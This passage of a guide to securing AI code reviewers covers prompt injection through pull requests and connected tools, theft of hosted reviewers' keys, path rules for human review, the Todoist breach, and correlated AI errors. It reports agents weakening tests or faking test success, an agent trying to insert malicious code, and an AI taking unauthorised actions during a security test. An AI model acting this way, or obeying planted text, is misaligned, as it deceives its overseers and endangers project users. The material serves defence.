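Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers catch more flaws when they write and run their own tests, so they would probably miss more if they were forbidden to run anything. A reviewer can also easily run submitted code by accident. Installing a package can start a script inside it, and a code checker can load an extension, as Rubocop did.

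Amiet thinks a service that runs dozens of constantly changing tools probably can't block every such route. He recommends assuming that a stranger's code will run, and running the tools in isolation with no credentials in their environment. A stranger who takes over the sandbox can then reach only the submitted code and the tools.

Blocking network access makes it harder for the code to send out anything it finds. Copilot's reviews run behind a firewall by default, but GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) warns that the firewall does not apply on self-hosted runners, which are machines that a project provides for its own jobs. Those machines may also hold other credentials, so they are a poor place to review strangers' code. GitHub has a separate firewall for ordinary workflows in technical preview. According to its overview of recent security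 changes, that firewall so far only records outgoing traffic and can't block it.

In Aikido's test, the agent leaked keys by putting them in an issue on GitHub, a site it was supposed to use, so a firewall would not have stopped the leak. The agent could both read secrets and publish text, and removing either ability would have prevented the leak.

### Whose instructions the reviewer follows

The reviewer's prompt, settings and any tool configuration should come from the protected main branch. Otherwise, a contributor could rewrite the prompt directly in the change under review, without needing prompt injection.

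Copilot used to follow this rule, but on 17 July 2026 GitHub changed it to read its instructions from the branch under review. The change also applies to agent skills, which are folders of instructions that can tell Copilot to use a team's internal tools. The new behavior is the wrong default for a public project that counts Copilot's approvals.

Connected services need the same care. Copilot reaches them through MCP servers, which link a model to outside tools and data. According to GitHub's documentation, reviews can use these connections by default. If a public project connects a private issue tracker, a stranger could name a confidential incident in a pull request's description, hoping that Copilot will look it up and quote it in a public comment. A project can avoid this by disconnecting private sources or turning off MCP tools for reviews.

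In its enterprise guidance on governing agents, GitHub recommends that humans review all repository changes, including those to agent configuration files and MCP settings. A project that lets Copilot approve changes to other files can still require human review for these.

### Separating reading from approving

The fixes for these incidents point to an arrangement in which the model that reads a stranger's text can't act on the repository, and the program that can act never takes orders from that text. A project could build it as follows:

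1. When a pull request arrives, a small program from the main branch records the pull request's number and the identifier of its latest commit. It copies that version of the code to a throwaway machine as plain files, without running any of it.
2. The AI reviewer reads the files there, using the prompt and settings from the main branch. The machine holds no credentials. Its only outside connection is to a relay, which adds the key for the model to each request and passes the request on to the model's provider.
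3. If the reviewer wants to run the submitted code, it does so on a second throwaway machine with no network access. On the reviewer's own machine, the code could overwrite the verdict.
4. The reviewer fills in a fixed form with a verdict and a list of findings, each with a file, a line, a severity and a short explanation.
5. A separate program, which contains no model, checks the form. It takes the commit identifier from the record made in step 1, not from the reviewer, and asks GitHub whether that commit is still the latest. It also checks that the change touches no files reserved for people.
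6. If every check passes, this program posts the verdict on that exact commit. It holds the only token that can write to pull requests, and the token can't change code. If the form is missing or malformed, the program posts no approval.

The project should also have GitHub dismiss approvals when new commits arrive, in case the contributor pushes one just as the program posts.

Looking up the commit independently helps protect against the attacks that Choi and colleagues describe. A stranger's text might cause the model to misidentify the commit it is reviewing or to attribute the description to a maintainer. The fixed program gets these facts from GitHub, so the model's errors can't change them.

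With this arrangement, a stranger who takes complete control of the reviewer still can't get a publishing token, access a shared cache or merge code. The most they can do directly is put a false entry on the form and waste some spending on the model, which the relay can cap.

A false entry can still be enough to get harmful code merged. If planted text leads the model to approve, the form will be valid, the commit will match and the fixed program will post the approval. The same happens if the model approves harmful code by mistake, because the program can check only which code the verdict refers to, not whether the verdict is right.

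A lone maintainer may find all this too much to build and look after, and a badly maintained relay would be another weakness. They can get most of the protection by keeping secrets out of the job as far as possible and using a reviewer that only comments, with a token that can't change code, so that there is no automated approval to steal or forge.

### One reviewer with access to many projects

A hosted reviewer saves projects this work, but it also concentrates access to all of them in one place. When Amiet wrote, users had installed CodeRabbit's GitHub app more than 80,000 times, and the company reported on its website that it had a million repositories under review, some of them probably on other platforms. Anyone with the app's private key could create an access token for any of its GitHub installations. Each token was short-lived, but that offered little protection because the key holder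 could create another.

The customers could not have prevented this by changing their own repositories. Amiet attacked the service from his own repository and never sent them a pull request, so even a project with no outside contributors and perfect workflow files would have been exposed.

*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes flaws in Qodo, another hosted reviewer like CodeRabbit. The flaws exposed a key with administrator rights over Qodo's Amazon cloud account, and an attacker could also have gained write access to its customers' repositories. Amiet wrote in 2025 that other vendors he had contacted never answered and that their products were still vulnerable.

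A thief who steals a hosted reviewer's key can do more damage if the project counts the reviewer's approvals. Suppose a project protects its main branch by requiring one approval. A thief with write access to the code could still push to other branches, but would need somebody to approve a change to the main branch. If the reviewer's approval counts, the thief can open a pull request from a throwaway account, approve it as the reviewer and merge it. Requiring a person's approval as well blocks that route, though not others. Amiet points out that the stolen key would also have let an attacker replace the downloadable files in a project's existing releases.

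One advantage of central services is that a single repair protects everyone. CodeRabbit fixed its flaw for all customers in half a day, while Cline left a report about its own workflow unanswered for more than five weeks. Small projects that write their own workflows may well make more mistakes than a company with a security team, but each mistake exposes only one project, and an attacker has to find each one separately.

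Before installing a hosted reviewer, a maintainer should read the permissions it requests, which GitHub displays, and prefer a reviewer that can't write to code. The maintainer can also install it only on the repositories that need it. Copilot has an advantage because GitHub already hosts the code and controls access to it, so a project that uses Copilot doesn't have to give another company the power to change its repository.

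## Deciding which changes still need a person

An AI reviewer that holds no keys can still approve harmful code by mistake. A project can limit the damage by deciding in advance which changes the reviewer may approve alone and which a person must read.

### Harm, reversibility and reach

A maintainer can sort changes by how much harm each could do if its author were hostile, how easily the project could undo it, and how many downstream users it would reach. These factors vary widely even within a small library, such as one that handles dates.

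| Change | Worst plausible harm | Undoing it | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling fix in the user guide | A confusing sentence | Revert the page in minutes | Readers of that page |
| Fix to leap-year arithmetic | Wrong dates in other people's records | Publish a new release, though the wrong dates stay in the records | Everyone who installs the release |
| New step in the release workflow | Theft of the publishing key | Replace the key and withdraw any forged release | Potentially every user |

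A single bad answer should send the change to a person. Averaging the answers would let a small, easily reverted edit through even if it could expose the publishing key before anyone reverted it.

A change is harder to undo in a library than on a website. A company can return its visitors to the old code by restoring the previous version of its site, but a maintainer who withdraws a bad release can't remove it from machines that have already installed it.

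The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind, a company that backs up other businesses' data, sorts its changes. North's example of a dangerous change is 12 lines that add an index to a database table of 50 million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down. A 3,000-line change that a tool has regenerated from a specification may carry almost no risk. Rewind has a size limit of around 10,000 lines, but only because no reviewer can keep track of more than that at once.

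### Fixed rules and models that rate risk

Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe how Vercel, a company that hosts websites, sorts its changes with a classifier built on Google's Gemini. The classifier reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels it high or low risk. A human must review high-risk changes, which include those to payments, infrastructure, security and authentication (the code that checks who a user is). Vercel's agent can approve low-risk changes, such as styling, tests, documentation and features that are switched off, on its own. The classifier has to quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, and each assessment costs about five cents.

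Rewind gives its models less power. A dozen or more specialised AI reviewers each look for one kind of problem, such as a leak between two customers' data, and a conventional program turns their findings into a decision. The program follows a policy file that requires a person to review changes to certain file paths, whatever the AI reviewers found. To write the policy, Rewind had an AI propose sensitive paths for every repository, and people then corrected each list.

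A model might recognise a dangerous line in an ordinary file, which a path rule can't do, but it also makes mistakes that a path rule wouldn't. Vercel's classifier labels 92% of security changes high-risk, so about 8 in 100 would merge without a human reviewer unless another rule stopped them. That figure is based on changes by the company's own engineers, who presumably weren't trying to hide anything. A hostile contributor could write the title and description to make a change look routine, a tactic that worked on several models in experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

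The point of attacking the classifier would be to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk. Phamous and colleagues therefore understate the danger when they say the worst result of a successful attack would be the approval of one low-risk change. Two fixed rules limit the damage by bypassing the model and always sending a change to a person if it affects 100 or more files or any protected path.

The platform should therefore decide which changes need a person from facts it can check, mainly the paths and types of the changed files. A contributor can't edit a workflow file without its path appearing in the diff. The platform may also use a model's rating to require human review of a change that the path rules would have let the AI reviewer approve, but it may never use the rating to waive human review that those rules require. An attacker who fools the model then gains no more than the path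 rules already allowed.

It is also safer to list the paths an AI reviewer may approve than those it may not. With a list of forbidden paths, someone who adds a new folder of release scripts has to remember to add it to the list.

### Files that people should review

Workflow files need the most protection because they can do harm before a release, and sometimes before a merge. Workflows run with the project's tokens, so one added line can send a publishing key to an attacker.

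Build and release scripts determine what goes into the archive that users install, and the XZ attacker used an altered build script to trigger the backdoor. The protected paths also need to include anything that the scripts and workflows run or read, such as a test helper or a code checker's settings. Otherwise a contributor can change what a protected workflow does by editing an unprotected script that it runs.

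A one-line change to a dependency list can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody on the project has read. Rewind lets its AI reviewer approve many dependency updates, but a large share of them are new versions of its own internal libraries, which its engineers have already reviewed and tested. An open-source library that depends on strangers' packages has no assurance that anyone has done the same for them.

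Authentication code belongs with the protected files because a small mistake there can let the wrong person in. Parsing code, which interprets input such as a written date, belongs there too because it often handles input from strangers, so an attacker can reach its flaws. Parsers written in C are also prone to memory errors, some of which even the best AI reviewers usually failed to name in tests by Melo and colleagues.

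Binary test files look like noise in a diff, which is why the XZ attacker could hide a payload in them. Sending them to a person doesn't help much by itself, since people can't read them either. The maintainer should ask for a short script that generates each file, run it, and compare the result with the submitted file.

The last group is the reviewer's own settings, including its instruction files, the list of paths it may approve and the list of people who must approve changes to other paths. A harmful edit to these settings weakens every later review. Rewind's policy requires a person for any change to who may approve future changes.

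Documentation changes are the best ones to leave to AI approval, with some exceptions. Installation pages contain commands that readers copy and run on their machines. Some documentation tools run a settings file as code when they build the pages. A file named AGENTS.md looks like documentation but gives instructions to coding agents.

### Enforcing the boundary

On GitHub, a project can enforce the boundary with a file named CODEOWNERS, which matches paths to the people responsible for them. If the project requires review from code owners, GitHub blocks a merge until an owner of each changed file has approved. For the date library, the file could be four lines long:

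```
*                        @datelib/maintainers
/docs/guide/*.md
/docs/guide/install.md   @datelib/maintainers
AGENTS.md                @datelib/maintainers
```

When several lines match a file, the last one applies. The first line gives every file an owner, and the second removes the owner from pages of the user guide. The third and fourth restore the owner for the installation page and for instructions to coding agents anywhere in the repository. A pull request that changes only guide pages needs one approval, which can come from anyone whose approval counts, including the AI reviewer. If the contributor also adds a workflow file, a maintainer has to approve the pull request.

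GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that would receive the change, so a contributor can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request. The project should set the same boundary in Copilot's own path setting, in case either one contains a mistake. The project also needs at least two owners for each protected path, because authors can't approve their own pull requests.

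None of these rules helps if somebody can change the main branch without a pull request. Plone, an open-source system for managing websites, had a security incident in January 2026. In *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes*, van Rees (2026) advised projects to disable force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history, on their main and maintenance branches. He also recommended regularly checking accounts for access tokens that their owners don't recognise.

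### Results at Vercel, Intercom and Rewind

The Vercel repository contains the company's website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Before the change, a person had to approve every one. Reviewers left no comment with more than half of their approvals, and they rubber-stamped 18% of pull requests in under five minutes.

Vercel introduced its classifier in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled changes without affecting merges while the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. In the second, engineers saw the labels and could dispute them. The agent's approval counted only in the third phase. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if the share of changes it reverted exceeded 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, or if rollbacks of the live site tripled.

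The agent now merges 58% of pull requests without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Review of high-risk changes may also have improved. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of them, up from 6.3%, and reached the large ones in 9 hours instead of 24.7. But human review did not guarantee safety, since the only rollback involving an incident followed a change that the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

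Vercel also takes precautions against manipulation. Its classifier can't run code or call other services, and Vercel strips invisible characters from what the classifier reads. Authors Vercel doesn't trust, including first-time contributors, never get an automatic approval. An open-source project that copied this rule would delegate much less than 58% of its changes, because so many of its contributors are new. The rule also wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who had contributed to XZ Utils for more than two years before the attack.

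Vercel's best evidence of safety is that it reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that still received it. Phamous and colleagues correctly conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference, but with so few reverts, a difference would have been hard to detect. Two reverts in 513 reviewed changes are consistent with a true revert rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%. If both groups had the same true rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time.

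The groups also differed. Engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they probably picked the ones they felt least sure about. If so, the reviewed changes were harder, and human review may have prevented some reverts. Vercel reverted 0.39% of the reviewed low-risk changes, compared with 1.7% of all changes before the trial. People reviewed both sets, so most of that gap is probably due to the low-risk changes being easier.

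If Vercel assigned low-risk changes to human review at random, it would need about 5,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. At 400 pull requests a week, reaching that number would take more than six months even if every change counted as low-risk.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, approves more than 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. According to North, who modeled Rewind on Intercom's experience, the company reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare authors rather than reviewers, so they don't show whether AI approval is safe. They may not even show that AI writes better code, since people may give it simpler tasks. Intercom also observed that all its past outages followed human-approved changes. If people approved nearly every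 change in those years, nearly every outage would have followed a human approval, however good the reviewers were.

Rewind's results are the most preliminary. Its AI reviewer covers more than 400 repositories and had been live for only a week when North reported on it, after a week of giving verdicts that didn't count. It had found about 40% of pull requests fit for automatic approval. When people also reviewed a change it had approved, they agreed about 99% of the time, although they may have seen its verdict first. Rewind had linked no reverts or incidents to its approvals. At 40 pull requests a day, two working weeks would produce about 160 favourable verdicts. Finding no reverts among 160 changes is consistent with a revert rate of up to about 2%, which is higher than Vercel's 1.7% for all changes before it delegated anything.

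Several of Rewind's safeguards would suit an open-source project. A person must merge any change that a bot wrote. Any engineer can demand a human review by leaving a one-line comment. When engineers persuade the team to silence a type of warning, it returns after 90 days unless somebody justifies silencing it again.

Rewind's default is for the AI reviewer to check a revised change only for whether it addresses the reviewer's earlier objections. This would be dangerous for changes from strangers, because attackers exploited the same weakness in tests by Gong and colleagues.

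All three companies were reporting on their own repositories, and Vercel sells the AI service that routes its classifier's requests. The results are useful evidence that delegating easy changes saves time. But because most contributors to these repositories are employees, the results are weak evidence about what would happen when anyone can submit a change.

### The Todoist breach

An AI reviewer faced a real attack in November 2026 at Todoist, a task-management app with more than 50 million users. The attacker had stolen a credential for the system that holds Todoist's code. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d'utilisateurs*, gives the company's timeline in universal time:

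| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 November, 14:04 | The attacker starts using the stolen credential, then alters workflows in three repositories to collect more credentials |
| 23 November, 06:06 | The attacker obtains a credential with administrator rights over the system that signs employees in, and takes over an employee's account |
| 08:20–08:22 | The attacker creates new accounts to keep access |
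| From 09:08 | The attacker can query databases and run commands on live systems |
| 12:45–12:51 | The attacker downloads the records of about 6% of users |
| 17:01 | Monitoring detects an unexpected administrator account |

The downloaded records contained email addresses and password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords). Todoist had made the hashes with an outdated method that it kept for people who hadn't changed their passwords in over ten years. The attacker also searched some users' tasks for keys to other services and read parts of emails through Todoist's Outlook add-in. According to SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026), the company found no sign that the attacker had used the stolen hashes to sign in to the accounts. Todoist has since disabled the affected passwords and replaced the exposed credentials (Faisal, *Todoist Confirms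 Data Breach*, 2026).

The AI reviewer's role emerged two days after the first reports. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026) relays posts by Todoist's chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, who wrote that the reviewer had treated the attacker's pull requests "like completely normal PRs" and that a junior developer would have raised the alarm. The reviewer used several leading models, and he believed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of them. He blamed its instructions, which weren't clear enough about looking for data theft. Todoist added a check for that on 24 November, the day after it discovered the breach.

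The next day Salihefendić added that the reviewer wasn't the root cause, because the pull requests had come from a trusted developer's account. The company's leading theory, still unconfirmed, is that someone compromised an employee's device.

It isn't established whether changes needed the reviewer's approval to be merged. Three weeks before the attack, Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, described the reviewer, Doistbot, as a tool to "complement human code reviews". That suggests its verdicts were advisory, but Salihefendić's statements, as Faisal reports them, leave open whether a person also approved the changes. The breach therefore shows that an AI reviewer missed an attack, but not that the attack got through because an AI approval counted toward merging.

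The merge may not have mattered. Todoist uses GitHub, where someone with write access can push an altered workflow to a new branch and have it run there with the repository's secrets. If the attacker did this, they had the credentials before any reviewer's decision could have an effect.

The rule that would have stopped the attacker depends on whether the altered workflows ran only after a merge or on a branch. In the first case, a code-owner rule on workflow files would have required a second person's approval, and that person might well have asked why a colleague was suddenly editing workflows in three repositories. In the second, Todoist needed to keep its secrets away from such jobs. GitHub lets a project release secrets only to jobs on the main branch, or only after a person approves the job. GitHub's access tokens also need a separate permission to change workflow files, so a developer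 who rarely edits workflows can use a token without that permission. Todoist's new check for data theft would help in the first case, but it relies on a model noticing the theft, which an attacker can disguise.

This case only partly applies to open source, because a stranger who opens a pull request from a fork normally gets no secrets. The attacker would need a stolen account or token. A stolen maintainer's account offers the same access as the Todoist developer's did, and the thief can also use it to reach downstream users. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who used a leaked key to steal GitHub tokens and then published a malicious release on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Open-source projects are also less likely to have a second person to question a strange workflow change, or a monitoring team to notice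 the consequences within 27 hours.

### A policy for 60 pull requests a month

Suppose the date library has three maintainers, who adopt the CODEOWNERS file above, and receives 60 pull requests a month: 25 to documentation, 15 to dependencies, 15 to source code and 5 to build or workflow files. If 4 of the documentation changes touch a protected file, such as the installation page, and the AI reviewer objects to one of the others, a person decides on those five.

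| Type of change | Pull requests | AI approval is enough | A person decides | Minutes per human review | Human minutes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 25 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Dependencies | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Source code | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| Build and workflow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 40 | | 825 |

Without delegation, the maintainers would spend 925 minutes a month on review. The AI reviewer takes over a third of the pull requests but saves only 100 minutes, or 11% of the time, because the changes that are safe to delegate are also the quickest to read. A figure like Vercel's 58% can overstate the time saved for the same reason. The greater benefit may be that contributors get their spelling fixes merged the same day.

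The maintainers can spend ten of the saved minutes reading two of the 20 approved changes, chosen at random. After a year, the AI would have approved about 240 changes. If none had caused trouble, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which is acceptable when the worst likely outcome is a confusing sentence.

The maintainers should keep reading source changes themselves, even though these take the most time, until their own trial shows a much lower error rate than the Django experiment did. They should use the AI reviewer's comments to read the changes faster. Suppose 10 of the 15 source changes each month are outside the parser and other sensitive code. Delegating those 10 would save another five hours a month. But if one in six were wrong and the AI reviewer accepted 47% of the wrong ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did at medium effort in the Django experiment, it would approve about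 nine wrong changes a year. The true number is probably lower, because the Django patches were unusually hard to judge, but each mistake could reach everyone who installs the next release.

Dependency updates take another 150 minutes, and an AI reviewer is a poor way to save that time, especially Copilot, which doesn't review dependency lists. A fixed rule for approving small updates, like the one in many Dependabot workflows, would be easier to defend. The rule should apply only after a new version has been public for some weeks, so that other people have had time to find problems. The library's maintainers would still read any change that adds a new package.

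## Keeping the second check independent of the first

The date library's maintainers still read source changes themselves, using the AI reviewer's comments. Each source change therefore gets two checks, but the second adds safety only if it catches faults that the first missed. A person who skims a change because the AI found nothing wrong will repeat the AI's mistakes. An AI reviewer may likewise miss mistakes in code written by a similar model.

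### How shared mistakes weaken two checks

Suppose two checks each miss a share p of faulty changes, and the correlation between their misses is r. When r is 0, missing a change in one check makes it no more likely that the other misses it. When r is 1, both miss exactly the same changes. The share that gets past both is:

joint miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each check misses 20% of faulty changes (p = 20%), then p² is 4% and p(1 − p) is 16%. Two independent checks would let through 4% of the faulty changes, and two checks with a correlation of 0.5 would let through 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%. The table shows the results for 100 faulty changes.

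| Correlation r | Missed by both checks | Caught by the second check, of the 20 the first missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

If two checks each miss 20% of bad code changes and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches half as many of the changes the first one missed as it would if the checks were independent. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal this, because each would still miss 20%.

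Two reviewers who never communicate can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Attackers make the problem worse, because someone who can test changes against both checks beforehand will submit only a change that passes both.

### AI review of AI-written code

When a coding agent writes a change, its own care over the code is the first check and the review is the second. On GitHub, AI often does both. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* lists Copilot, Codex, Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q among the agents that both write and review pull requests. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that had any recorded review, and people alone reviewed 8.1%. Both took part in the rest. Some people may also have read the code without commenting.

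Even *The End of Code Review*, which argues for replacing human inspection, concedes that a model family may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write.

Different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

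AI-written programs show a pattern similar to the one found with multiple-choice questions, though the tasks are very different. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had separately written the same missile-defence program. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an entry test, and the researchers ran these on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

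Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same could happen in a pull request if the author and the reviewer both work from a vague bug report. A maintainer can reduce that risk by writing down the expected result, such as the date one year after 29 February.

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

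*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the possible benefit such voting achieves, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Telling the same model to "act as a security expert" is therefore probably a weak way to get a second opinion.

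Reviewing is a different task from writing, however, and a model can recognise many of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 pieces of vulnerable code that the same models had written. A mathematical tool had proved that each vulnerability was real. When asked to look for security problems, the models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21%). A self-review can therefore be well worth the small effort. But the test contained only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the models would flag sound code.

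### Whether models favour their own code

A model may also judge its own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write patches and then rate them, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The models were more lenient in the same conversation, especially towards incorrect code. In one experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted malicious instruction when it rated the patch in the same conversation rather than a new one.

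Seeing the conversation that produced the code affected a model's leniency more than knowing who wrote the code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect, and allowing it more reasoning did not consistently make it less lenient. A project should therefore start each review in a new session that contains the code and the requirements but not the earlier conversation.

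There is less evidence that models prefer code simply because it is in their own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, 63% and 64% of the time. Much of Claude's preference was for code with written documentation, and no clear self-preference remained after the researchers removed such style differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier measurements often counted a correct preference for better answers as self-preference. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text. Basing the verdict on a test result, where possible, should reduce it.

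### A second model or a second vendor

A fresh session may remove leniency, but it adds no new knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model does. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors.

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance.

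The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Song's counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. If two reviewers each missed 20% of faulty changes and their misses had that correlation, about 9% would get past both. That is less than half of what one reviewer would miss, but more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The estimate is rough because Song matched findings to errors automatically, the materials were in Korean, and the mixed pair was the best of several possible combinations.

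In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it matters which model writes the code and which reviews it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and returned it either unchanged or corrected.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
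| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude's reviews raised the share of Codex's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired no more of the failures than Claude did itself, and it broke 13 working programs. A reviewer that only approves or rejects can't break code, but the same mistaken objections would make it reject sound changes.

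A maintainer should therefore choose a second reviewer mainly for its ability, and prefer a different vendor when two are about equally good. Requiring both reviewers to approve is the safest way to combine them. *The End of Code Review* recommends this kind of consensus, and also recommends that reviewers report their uncertainty. Requiring both approvals does cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, together they could reject up to 10%.

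A second check may be more independent if it doesn't rely on a model's opinion. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, running a known exploit caught three harmful changes that four kinds of stricter AI review had all missed. Tests lose this advantage if the agent that wrote the change can also weaken them. GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests warns that some agents get a failing change through by removing tests or making a test command report success regardless of the result. The guide recommends blocking any change that weakens the tests without explanation and asking for a new test that fails on the old code.

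### One person behind both the change and the approval

Suppose a maintainer tells an agent to rewrite the date library's parser. The agent opens the pull request from its own account, and the maintainer approves it. The platform records two accounts, but only one person has taken part. An attacker who has stolen the maintainer's account can do the same.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same user both submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Merging isn't the same as approving, and many of these repositories may not have required approval. The paper still suggests that projects using coding agents require approval from a third party.

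When GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent in 2025, it barred the person who asked the agent for a pull request from approving it. If an agent works through its user's own account, GitHub's older rule against authors approving their own pull requests applies. But GitHub can't apply either rule if it doesn't know who is directing the agent, so a maintainer who runs an agent under a separate bot account can still approve its work unless the project forbids it.

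If a project counts an AI reviewer's approval, a maintainer can also get around the second check by directing one agent to write the change and asking Copilot to approve it. Neither account belongs to the maintainer, but no second person has seen the code. A project can prevent this by treating whoever directed the agent as the author, requiring that person's name in the pull request, and requiring another person's approval for changes to any protected file. A lone maintainer can't meet that last requirement and should treat the AI review as a useful check rather than a second person's approval.

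The project also can't assume that an AI contributor will be honest, refuse harmful requests, or behave well when no one has asked it to do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. AISI, the UK institute that ran the test, reports in its *Incident Report* (2026) that an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

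### When people see the AI's verdict first

A human reviewer has knowledge that the models lack, but may contribute less of it after reading the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 experienced reviewers, who examined programs with and without an AI-written review. When reviewers had the AI's review, they concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

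An AI's comments help reviewers find extra minor problems, but they can also draw attention away from the rest of the code. If the AI misses a serious fault, the reviewer is then less likely to read that part of the code closely. This makes the two checks more likely to miss the same faults, including ones the reviewer would have found alone.

People may also react differently to code that an agent wrote. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, with the project's existing functions. They scored each pull request by its closest match, so a high score can mean that the code repeats something the project already has. By this measure, agents' pull requests were nearly twice as redundant as people's, averaging 0.29 against 0.15.

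Huang and colleagues then used a model to classify the emotions in review comments across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' code contained less anger and disgust and were more often neutral or joyful. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant.

GitHub's guide goes further and says that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code, which the study didn't measure. It looked at the tone of comments, not at how often reviewers approved code or missed faults. The calm tone also has a less worrying explanation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* classified 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests as commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests. An instruction to fix a line would naturally sound neutral, and there is little reason to be angry with a program.

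Other studies differ on how much effort people put into reviewing agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Reviewers may let a larger share of agents' changes pass without comment but work harder on the ones they question.

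There is little evidence that adding AI improves reviews overall. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Using agents was associated with faster decisions in some projects but not with better reviews. Faster decisions still matter to contributors who have been waiting for weeks.

### Reading the code before the verdict

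A reviewer's judgement stays independent if they write down a verdict before they see the AI's. They can then read the AI's comments and correct anything they missed. On GitHub, a maintainer can turn off automatic Copilot reviews and request one only after finishing their own.

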